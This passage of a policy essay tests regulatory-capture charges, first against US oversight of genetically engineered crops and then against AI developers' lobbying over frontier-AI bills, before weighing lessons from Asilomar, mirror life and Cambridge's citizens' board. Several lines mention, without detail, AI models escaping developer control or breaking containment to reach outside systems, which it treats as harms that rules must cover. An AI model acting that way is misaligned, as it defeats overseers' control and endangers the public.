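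Taylor's later career offers evidence both for and against capture. In 1994 he moved to the Agriculture Department, where he made it illegal to sell raw ground beef containing a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, against the wishes of the meat industry. He was a vice president at Monsanto in the late 1990s and later returned to FDA to run its food programme. Carpenter and Moss describe a kind of capture in which regulators come to think like the industry without noticing it. Taylor might fit that description, but so might many honest people who have worked in both government and industry. It is plausible that his background tilted the plant policy, but nobody has produced a document to show it.

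### The Agriculture Department's approvals

USDA decides whether farmers may grow an engineered crop. Under its rules until 2020, a developer needed permission for each outdoor trial and could then petition USDA to stop regulating the crop. If USDA agreed, anyone could plant it anywhere. The department also promotes American farming and farm exports. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1999) called it both biotechnology's regulator and its "ardent booster".

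By 2020 USDA had granted more than 100 of these petitions and had not refused one outright. That record could reflect either a lenient regulator or cautious applicants. Companies choose what to submit and are unlikely to spend years preparing a petition they expect to fail. Applicants also withdrew some petitions that USDA might have turned down.

The department's inspector general provided better evidence in December 2005. Auditors visited trial sites and found that officials lacked basic information about some of them, including exactly where the crops were and what had happened to them after harvest. At two sites, developers had kept large harvests of engineered, drug-producing crops in storage for more than a year without the department's knowledge.

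The audit is strong evidence for Carpenter and Moss's second condition, since losing track of experimental drug crops is clearly against the public interest. It provides little evidence for the third, because a small office with too many trials to inspect would produce the same findings without any action by companies. USDA could also be tough, at least after something had gone wrong. In 2007 the garden company Scotts agreed to pay $500,000 after its experimental herbicide-tolerant grass spread beyond a test site in Oregon.

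USDA then lost two court cases. It had stopped regulating Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant alfalfa in 2005 after a fairly short environmental review. In 2007 a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, held that the law required a full environmental impact statement, because the engineered alfalfa might cross with the crops of organic and conventional farmers. In 2009 another federal judge in the state, Jeffrey White, reached the same conclusion about herbicide-tolerant sugar beets, and the next year he cancelled their approval. By then the engineered beets made up about 95 percent of the American sugar beet crop.

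In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that Breyer had gone too far in banning nearly all planting while USDA prepared its environmental impact statement, but it left in place his finding that the department had broken the law. USDA completed the statements for both crops and then approved both again. That could mean that the first decisions were right, or that the department had decided the outcome before it did the reviews.

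In December 2010, USDA published its environmental impact statement on genetically engineered alfalfa and said it was considering an approval with conditions, such as minimum distances from fields of ordinary alfalfa. Farm groups and members of Congress objected. In late January 2011, the department approved the crop without conditions, arguing that it had no power to restrict a plant that posed no risk as a pest.

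This is the closest thing in the record to a visible shift under pressure, but the evidence for capture has gaps. The conditions would have protected some farmers' income more than anyone's health, the legal argument was serious enough that an appeals court accepted it in 2013, and many of the objectors were farmers who wanted the seed. Weak capture is plausible here.

### The 2020 rule and its defeat in court

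In May 2020 USDA replaced its system with a rule that exempted plants with certain small genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have achieved. The rule also exempted new versions of a crop with a trait that the department had already reviewed. Developers could decide for themselves that their plants qualified, and asking the department to confirm this was optional.

Critics saw USDA's 2020 rule as another case of self-policing, and the National Family Farm Coalition and other groups sued. On 2 December 2024 James Donato, a federal judge in California, struck down the whole rule. He found that USDA had not adequately explained why it departed from its earlier conclusions, including its view that it should use its powers over weeds as well as plant pests. The department returned to its pre-2020 rules, so developers again had to seek permits and petition for release from regulation.

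The department's unexplained change of position is what one would expect from a captured agency, but also from a hurried one, and the judge did not say that companies had caused it. Companies had asked for exemptions, but so had university plant breeders, who could rarely afford the old process. Corrosive capture is therefore at most a plausible explanation for the 2020 rule.

The exemptions are some evidence against the opposite charge, that large companies controlled the department and wanted costly rules to keep out small competitors. The department tried to use the exemptions to make entry much cheaper.

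### Whether safe crops answer the charge

Defenders of the system usually reply that the crops are safe. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that the engineered crops had caused environmental problems. But it found that weeds had become resistant to the herbicide glyphosate where farmers relied on it heavily, which it called a major agricultural problem.

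Krimsky, the historian of the recombinant DNA controversy, reported with a colleague the following year that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the Academies had not disclosed. These conflicts are a reason to read the report more carefully, but they do not overturn its findings, which largely agree with those of other scientific bodies.

The findings weaken the charge of corrosive capture but don't refute it. If the public's only interest is that food be safe to eat, lenient rules did the public little harm. But people also have an interest in knowing what they are eating, and organic farmers have an interest in keeping engineered pollen out of their fields. The committee could also judge only the crops that companies had sold, so the rules could still have been too weak to stop a harmful crop that no company had tried to sell.

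Some people think the regulation was always excessive. A comment from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argued that the agencies' approach conflicted with scientific consensus, because genetic engineering is a refinement of techniques breeders have long used. The National Academies committee partly agreed, recommending that regulators choose which plants to test by how new and potentially hazardous their traits are, regardless of how the plants were produced. On that view, regulators scrutinized some engineered crops too much and some conventionally bred ones too little.

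### What approval costs a large and a small firm

If the rules were excessive, large companies may have had a reason to like them. An approval costs roughly the same whether the seed is planted on a thousand acres or ten million, so it takes a larger share of revenue from a firm with a small market. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman making this point about the FDA's drug rules, which large established firms can afford much more easily than small innovators can.

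The most cited cost figures for crops come from the consultancy Phillips McDougall, which surveyed six large companies in 2011 for their trade association, CropLife International. Discovering, developing and getting approval for a new engineered trait cost $136 million on average, of which $35.1 million, or about 26 percent, went on regulation. A 2022 update put the total lower, at $115 million, and the regulatory part higher, at about $43 million. The companies had an interest in making regulation look expensive. In 2007, an independent estimate by Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford put the cost of getting a new engineered maize approved at between about $6 million and $15 million.

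Suppose two firms each sell a trait to farmers for ten years at $10 an acre. The large firm's trait covers 20 million acres of a major crop each year, and the small firm's covers 200,000 acres of a minor crop. The large firm spends $100.9 million on research and development, which is the survey's total minus regulatory costs. The small firm has licensed a university's discovery and spends only $5 million. The acreages, the price and the $5 million are invented for illustration.

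| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Income over ten years | $2,000 million | $20 million |
| Research and development | $100.9 million | $5 million |
| Profit before regulatory costs | $1,899.1 million | $15 million |
| Regulatory cost | $35.1 million | $35.1 million |
| Regulatory cost per acre per year | $0.18 | $17.55 |
| Profit after regulatory costs | $1,864 million | A loss of $20.1 million |

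Regulation costs the large firm less than 2 percent of its profit but turns the small firm's profit into a loss. To break even, the small firm would have to sell its trait on about 401,000 acres a year, compared with 50,000 if approval were free. With the 2007 estimates, it would make about $9 million at the low end and break even at the high end. Whether the rules would keep this firm out therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right.

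The published figures also include the cost of approvals in other countries that import the crop, so American rules account for only part of the total. A firm that sells a crop only at home can spend less. A few small developers did win approval. Cornell University and the University of Hawaii won it in 1996 for a virus-resistant papaya, and Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a small Canadian company, won it in 2015 for an apple that does not turn brown.

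Approval costs therefore weigh more heavily on small developers and quite likely kept some useful minor crops off the market. The claim that large companies sought the rules to disadvantage smaller rivals is plausible for the late 1980s, when Monsanto asked for regulation that it could afford better than they could. But the only reported motive is that Monsanto wanted to reassure the public. The claim is unsupported for later years, because Monsanto wanted its foods to reach the market faster and FDA's 1992 policy spared small firms a costly approval as well.

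Large companies' dominance of the seed business is weak evidence of capture too, because they owned many of the important patents and bought seed companies that could sell their traits. Better evidence would be a document showing that a company weighed how a proposed rule would affect smaller competitors.

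## Testing capture claims about AI developers

AI developers face the same two charges as the crop companies. Some critics say leading developers want rules only large firms can afford. Others say developers are weakening the rules and trying to stop states from passing stricter ones. Under the three-part test, critics making either charge must show that policy shifted away from the public interest, that the industry intended the shift, and that the industry helped to cause it.

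### The charge that rules would shut out startups

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body that would test models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called the body a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts.

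Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) applies the fixed-cost argument from engineered crops to safety audits, and contrasts audits with liability, which grows with the harm a product does. The article cites the lack of any mention of product liability in Amodei's September essay as a reason for suspicion. That objection is weaker now because, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei wrote in November that complying with regulation should not protect AI companies from liability.

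The charge became more specific on 17 October, after the leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft counted any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

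### Who would have to comply

In his November essay, Amodei replied that the regulation Anthropic has supported, including its current proposals, applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to him, reprints the statement. The statement doesn't define "frontier companies", and "disproportionately" allows for some duties on other companies. In June, Amodei had proposed mandatory testing for models "above a threshold of compute" without giving a number.

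The actual thresholds are more informative than anyone's description of them:

| Measure | Main threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $500 million in revenue | Passed |
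| Utah's HB 286 | 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Died in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Before the House |
| Anthropic's draft | 10^25 operations | Under revision |

Sacks is right that the draft's computing threshold reaches well below the frontier, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^25 operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many startups can raise. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A reply to Amodei quoted by Hot Air puts today's frontier models at about 10^27, which would cost about $1.4 billion. The threshold would also cover more companies every year as chips get cheaper.

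A revenue threshold protects small firms better. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 50 percent of revenue for a startup with $10 million, 1 percent for a company with $500 million, and less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, which could raise the cost.

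Lawfare notes that startups dispute Amodei's claim that such laws spare them. They may worry about reaching the threshold later, or about large customers demanding the same paperwork from every supplier. But the entry-barrier charge is unsupported for the state laws Anthropic backed, because those laws put most of their burden on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic meant to keep startups out.

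The draft is harder to judge because, without a revenue threshold, it could burden some startups far more than Anthropic. That would be an effect, but the test also covers intent. Anthropic may have copied the number from the EU's AI Act, or chosen it because smaller models are becoming more dangerous. The charge of capture would become plausible if Anthropic had considered a higher threshold and rejected it for commercial reasons. Capture would also require the draft to change policy, which it had not done by early December.

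### Anthropic's draft and the charge of weakening the rules

Most of the draft's other critics thought it too weak. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this list leaves out harms such as fraud.

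Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The evaluators would not need a licence. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

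The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also override many state rules, but it would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary suspend a model directly. Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft was better than the act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports Anthropic's defense of its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse but had to remain usable. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,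 quotes most of this reply and rejects it, objecting that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen far below the damage thresholds. Cimino did point to changes made after the summer's incidents, such as letting a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model and requiring a report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

The better criticism of the draft is that its standard was not very strong, not that it looks inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier position. In May 2025, Anthropic was lobbying Congress to reject a federal ban on state AI laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). But that ban came with no federal standard, and Cimino says Anthropic has accepted since 2024 that a very strong standard could replace state rules. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei argued that federal law should mainly be a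 floor that states could exceed.

Anthropic also had a reason besides profit to want a court involved, since the government had forced two of its models offline in June. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reports that Bullock thought even someone who cared about safety might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Thezvi concludes instead that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. Both may be right, because the same clause would protect Anthropic from fair and unfair orders.

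The draft shows that Anthropic was willing to offer Congress weaker enforcement than a pending bill would provide. It does not show capture, because no law had changed. Newsquawk relays a report from unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a separate Senate bill. That would be evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

### What developers wanted from state bills

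California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. After legislators narrowed the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he later said he had mixed feelings about it. OpenAI opposed even the narrower version, and the governor vetoed it.

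Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September of the following year, shortly after legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and after the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit the whole industry. Anthropic has since proposed compulsory audits, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it wanted the audits removed.

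New York's RAISE Act is stronger evidence of weakening. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and in December she agreed to sign a version that lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

If the legislature's version fairly represents the public interest, policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's wishes after the industry asked for changes. But Hochul also wanted New York's law to resemble California's, and President Trump had just ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. Either could explain much of the change, so corrosive capture is plausible but has not been shown.

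AI developers do not always want the same legislation. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that this protection would have covered cases where AI had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's support is good evidence that it wanted less liability, and anyone who considers Anthropic's draft too lenient should judge SB 3444 at least as harshly.

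### Lobbying, campaign money and jobs

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study affiliated with the RAND Corporation, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These were the channels of influence they mentioned most often:

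| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Seventeen interviews can show how companies might influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The experts also spoke before any state laws on frontier AI had passed.

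Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The campaign money was larger and went to both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterm campaigns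 but later took back $25 million, according to a New York Times reporter quoted by thezvi.

These sums fit the charge that AI developers lobby to weaken rules better than the charge that they lobby for rules that keep competitors out, since the largest went to groups that wanted fewer rules. But the sums are weak evidence that the spending worked. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Democrats' victories in November also made a weak federal law less likely.

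People have moved in both directions between government and industry. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) criticises Anthropic for hiring Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly from the Biden administration. Kelly had directed the government institute that tests AI models. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had been the institute's head of AI safety. Sriram Krishnan went the other way in 2025, from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House as an adviser on AI. As with Michael Taylor at the FDA, these moves give people a motive and useful contacts, but nobody has linked them to a particular change in the rules.

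Sacks should face the same test as the companies he accuses. He is a technology investor. He said he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold most of their AI investments, but Craft invested in the AI startup Vultron while he worked at the White House. Vultron's announcement mentioned his government job, according to tportal. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, in which he directed Sacks to help draft a proposal for a federal law that would override them.

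Many investors and technology companies wanted that policy, and the official who helped develop it came from their industry. But Trump had opposed AI regulation from the start of his term and might well have signed the order anyway, much as President Bush might have chosen a lenient crop policy without Monsanto. Corrosive capture is plausible here too, for much the same reasons as in New York.

### Whether public debate prevents capture

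The economist Alex Tabarrok defends the developers on different grounds. According to UA.News, he argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are wary of the industry. Public interest was high by the end of 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

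What happened to Anthropic's draft bill partly supports him. Within days of the leak, strangers had read it, compared it with the FRONTIER Act and got the company to promise changes. Few members of the public looked that closely at the FDA's 1992 policy on engineered food.

But the draft became public only because someone leaked it. Companies also had private access to the White House. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order to review new models before release. The order then became a voluntary scheme. Alberto, in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, says this was because Trump did not want to be called a regulator. If so, the president, not the companies, weakened the order.

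Tabarrok's argument is a reason to think capture of the whole debate is less likely. It applies less well to details few voters will follow, such as who licenses an evaluator or how a court weighs the evidence. Officials will keep settling these details for years after a law passes, when the public may have lost interest.

### What crops suggest and how 2027 could test it

The history of genetically engineered crops suggests that capture is more likely to take the form of weakened rules. Monsanto asked for regulation before it had engineered crops to sell, and reportedly wanted to move quickly once it did. Leading AI developers already have products that earn billions of dollars, so strict rules that delay a release cost them a great deal. They still benefit from public trust, which gives them a good reason to want some regulation, but like Monsanto they may prefer rules that reassure people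 without slowing sales much.

High fixed costs could still hurt startups, as they probably hurt small crop developers, without anyone planning it. But there is also evidence against applying the crop pattern to Anthropic. In November Amodei asked for a federal law with stronger powers than the October draft, including the power to block training, and a company that only wanted light rules would have had little reason to ask for that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes critics who consider even this proposal too weak, but they want a ban on superintelligence, and declining to support a ban is not evidence of capture.

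Several things that could happen in 2027 would help to settle these charges:

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers want to shut out startups | A large developer opposes an exemption for small firms, and Congress passes a law without one | Large developers support a revenue threshold of about $500 million, and Congress adopts it |
| Developers weaken federal rules | Congress drops licensed audits, the power to block models or states' right to go further, using wording that developers supplied | Developers lobby for these provisions, and Congress keeps them |
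| Investors and companies captured White House policy on state laws | Records show that they wrote the policy or changed officials' minds | Records show that officials had settled on the policy before the companies asked for it |

Anthropic's revised draft should be the first of these tests. If it restores states' powers and requires licensed evaluators, the October version will look more like a mistake or a cautious opening offer. If Anthropic asks for stronger rules in public while its lobbyists seek weaker ones in private, the charge that it is weakening regulation will become much more convincing. Lobbying reports alone will not reveal this, because they list the bills a company discussed but need not include what it asked for. Congressional offices could help by publishing the drafts that companies send them.

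## Deciding how far the comparison with biotechnology holds

People who use biotechnology's history to predict what AI developers will do assume that the same causes operate in both fields, but a resemblance between the fields is not enough to show this. A difference between the fields may invalidate one lesson without affecting another, so it makes more sense to test each lesson separately than to accept or reject the whole comparison.

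### A procedure for testing a comparison

Someone who wants to test a lesson from history can do it in four steps:

1. Name the mechanism, meaning how one thing brought about another in the old case.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check each condition in the new case.
4. If several possible causes occurred together in the old case, look for another case where only some of them did.

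The pause that biologists kept in 1974 may not show that AI developers could keep one. Biologists probably complied partly because they needed to publish their work, and publishing a forbidden result would have been embarrassing. AI companies do not have the same need to publish, so embarrassment would do less to restrain them.

The 1974 moratorium was short and narrow, and the field was fairly small, with little commercial money. Because these conditions occurred together, we can't tell from the moratorium alone which mattered most.

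### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the RAND Corporation, compared AI with four older technologies. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He scored the four on these criteria:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
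|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer expects different kinds of AI to need different rules, so he does not score AI as a whole. He thinks genetic engineering may be a useful model for AI that is dangerous but easy to develop. He looks to nuclear controls for dangerous AI that takes great resources and depends on equipment a government can monitor. Frontier models are expensive to train and need large numbers of specialised chips, so by these criteria their developers look more like nuclear programmes than the genetic engineering laboratories of 1974.

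His scores for genetic engineering describe policy at the time of Asilomar, but the "No" for military uses is still doubtful, since some scientists there already feared such uses. He also lists private companies' lead in development as a similarity between genetic engineering and AI, but companies did not yet lead genetic engineering in 1974.

Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed unless people agree about the risks, though he adds that an incident might change this if it made the public starkly aware of the danger. Events in 2026 fit his view fairly well, because serious incidents led individual companies to pause but did not lead to a joint pause. However, the biologists also disagreed about how large their risk was. They still agreed that it was worth checking before they went on, which is easier for competitors to accept than a shared estimate of the risk.

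### Five differences besides who leads the research

Biologists became less worried as they did more experiments, and NIH relaxed its rules accordingly, but AI developers reported more serious incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. This difference weakens the lesson that companies will keep following voluntary rules, because the rules biotechnology firms followed kept getting less burdensome. The case for starting cautiously and adjusting the rules to the evidence is unaffected, since developers can tighten rules as well as loosen them. Incidents may also make restraint easier to arrange. OpenAI's broadest pause followed an incident, whereas Berg's committee had to persuade colleagues to hold back because of a hypothetical danger.

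Containment is also harder for AI, although biologists did not always manage it either. On 4 June 1982, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the company's president took water samples from nearby sewers afterward. Biogen could at least say that the organism was not dangerous, and laboratory strains of *E. coli* generally survive poorly outside the lab. Stolen model weights, by contrast, work as well for the thief as for the developer, and the thief can copy them without limit.

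Encryption is a closer parallel here. According to Vermeer, American export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. So the lesson that good containment can make risky research acceptable applies less strongly to AI. Matching security to the danger before work begins still applies, and is more important when nobody can recover what has leaked.

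Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted to defer because biologists choose in advance which pieces of DNA to join. The developer of a general-purpose model has less control over what the model will be able to do. Training that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking, and the developer learns how much better by testing it. This makes it harder to stop only the dangerous part of the research. Developers can still sort models by their measured abilities, as their safety frameworks do, and restrict particular uses.

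The biologists also worked during the Cold War, but neither superpower openly treated gene splicing as a race it had to win. The Soviet delegation at Asilomar said that a politically divided world could have an undivided scientific community. In a September 2026 column, Oh Se-jung, a former president of Seoul National University, argues that the American and Chinese governments oppose AI restrictions because they distrust each other. He also doubts that inspectors could monitor data centres as easily as they monitor uranium enrichment plants.

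This rivalry makes it less likely that an agreement among scientists could sustain a worldwide pause. The secret Soviet weapons work had already given reason to doubt that one could. The rivalry matters much less for national safety rules or a company's own short pause, because neither needs China's consent.

Finally, AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. NIH took about 16 months after Asilomar to issue its Guidelines, and in that time biology advanced only as fast as biologists could work. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would advance as much in 16 months as it would have in 32 months at the pace of a year earlier. AI developers therefore can't count on having time to settle the details after a short pause. This makes it more useful to state the conditions for resuming work before resuming it, as the biologists did.

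### Mirror life and the five proposed conditions

A more recent pause in biology helps separate some of the causes that occurred together in 1974. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) explains that our antibodies might not work against such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally attack bacteria might not detect it. The bacterium could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

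Some scientists once expected this separateness to make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that George Church and Ed Regis had proposed it in a book as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. In December 2024 a group of scientists argued the opposite in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on Japanese meetings about the subject, they said that nobody should create mirror life unless new evidence dispelled the concerns. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had helped run a project on mirror cells funded by the American government.

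Ireland reports that no research group is known to be trying to make mirror organisms. A May 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, credits five conditions for this and argues that AI fails all of them. Checking them against the 1974 moratorium as well gives a more mixed result:

| Proposed condition | Mirror life since 2024 | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
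| The field agrees that nobody could contain the harm | Largely met | Not met; biologists disagreed about the danger | Not met |
| No commercial money has gone into the dangerous capability | Met | Nearly met | Not met |
| The community is small enough to coordinate | Met | Partly met; the method was easy to learn | Partly met; a few companies lead, but they compete |
| No state has staked its position on getting there first | Met, as far as anyone knows | Met in public | Not met |
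| The pioneers will give up their own work | Met | Met for the deferred experiments | Partly met; some have paused for weeks |

The column suggests that the mirror-life pause might have failed if any condition had been missing. The 1974 moratorium held without the first condition, so a pause does not always need all five. The column's assessment of AI is also a little too harsh, at least as of the end of 2026, because only a few companies can train frontier models and the heads of several have called for a slower pace.

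It also leaves out an important reason the mirror-life pause was easy to accept. Experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so hardly anyone had to abandon an experiment that was about to succeed. Researchers can also continue to study single mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. A list of conditions drawn from one success will probably include some irrelevant ones and can easily miss important ones.

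Mirror life helps to separate two readings of Berg's warning about corporate scientists, one about companies' dominance of a field and the other about commercial money in a particular capability. By 2024 biotechnology was a large industry, yet biologists could still renounce mirror life, which nobody was selling. Commercial money in the capability therefore seems to matter more. The pause also held without a single main funder like NIH, since the European Union, the United States and China had all paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. But we cannot tell from this case whether scientists would hold back once a capability was making money.

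Restraint may become harder to maintain as useful research gets closer to the forbidden goal of making mirror bacteria. Ireland quotes a March 2026 warning from a United Nations advisory board that laboratories had already made enzymes able to copy mirror genetic material. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) argues that discussion has concentrated too much on the dangers, and it gives more attention to the opportunities.

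The practical lesson for AI developers is to rule out a specific dangerous ability before any product depends on it. The *Mint* column suggests AI that designs organisms on its own might be narrow enough for this approach.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a high-containment (P3) laboratory in Cambridge. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a local newspaper and called public hearings. In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a nurse, a nun, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. According to Cambridge Day, none of the members had experience in biological research.

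The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council enacted almost all of the board's recommendations the next month. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* applied the NIH Guidelines to "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, so it formally covered private companies, which Congress never managed to do.

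A 2026 opinion article in the Observer claims that biotechnology companies settled in Cambridge because its rules were clear, and uses the story to argue for citizens' assemblies on AI. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) is a scholarly source for the idea, and argues that the city's strict ordinance unexpectedly anchored the industry there. The obvious rival explanation is that companies wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Comparing Cambridge with Boston and Somerville helps to separate the two explanations, because those cities were also close to the universities but had no such rules in 1980.

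Scheffler found internal documents from Biogen, which chose Cambridge that year. The company's American advisers said that being close to MIT or Harvard was key. An executive acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than elsewhere in the country, but he had found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy. He preferred Cambridge partly because it had already been through its fight over DNA, while the surrounding cities were unpredictable.

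Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open in cities neighbouring Cambridge. Somerville's officials refused it a permit after residents objected. It opened a laboratory in Boston, but only after protests and a new ordinance much like Cambridge's. It moved to Cambridge in 1982, partly because it had no room in Boston for manufacturing.

In California, companies sought out towns with lenient rules. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because its managers feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and the industry grew quickly there too.

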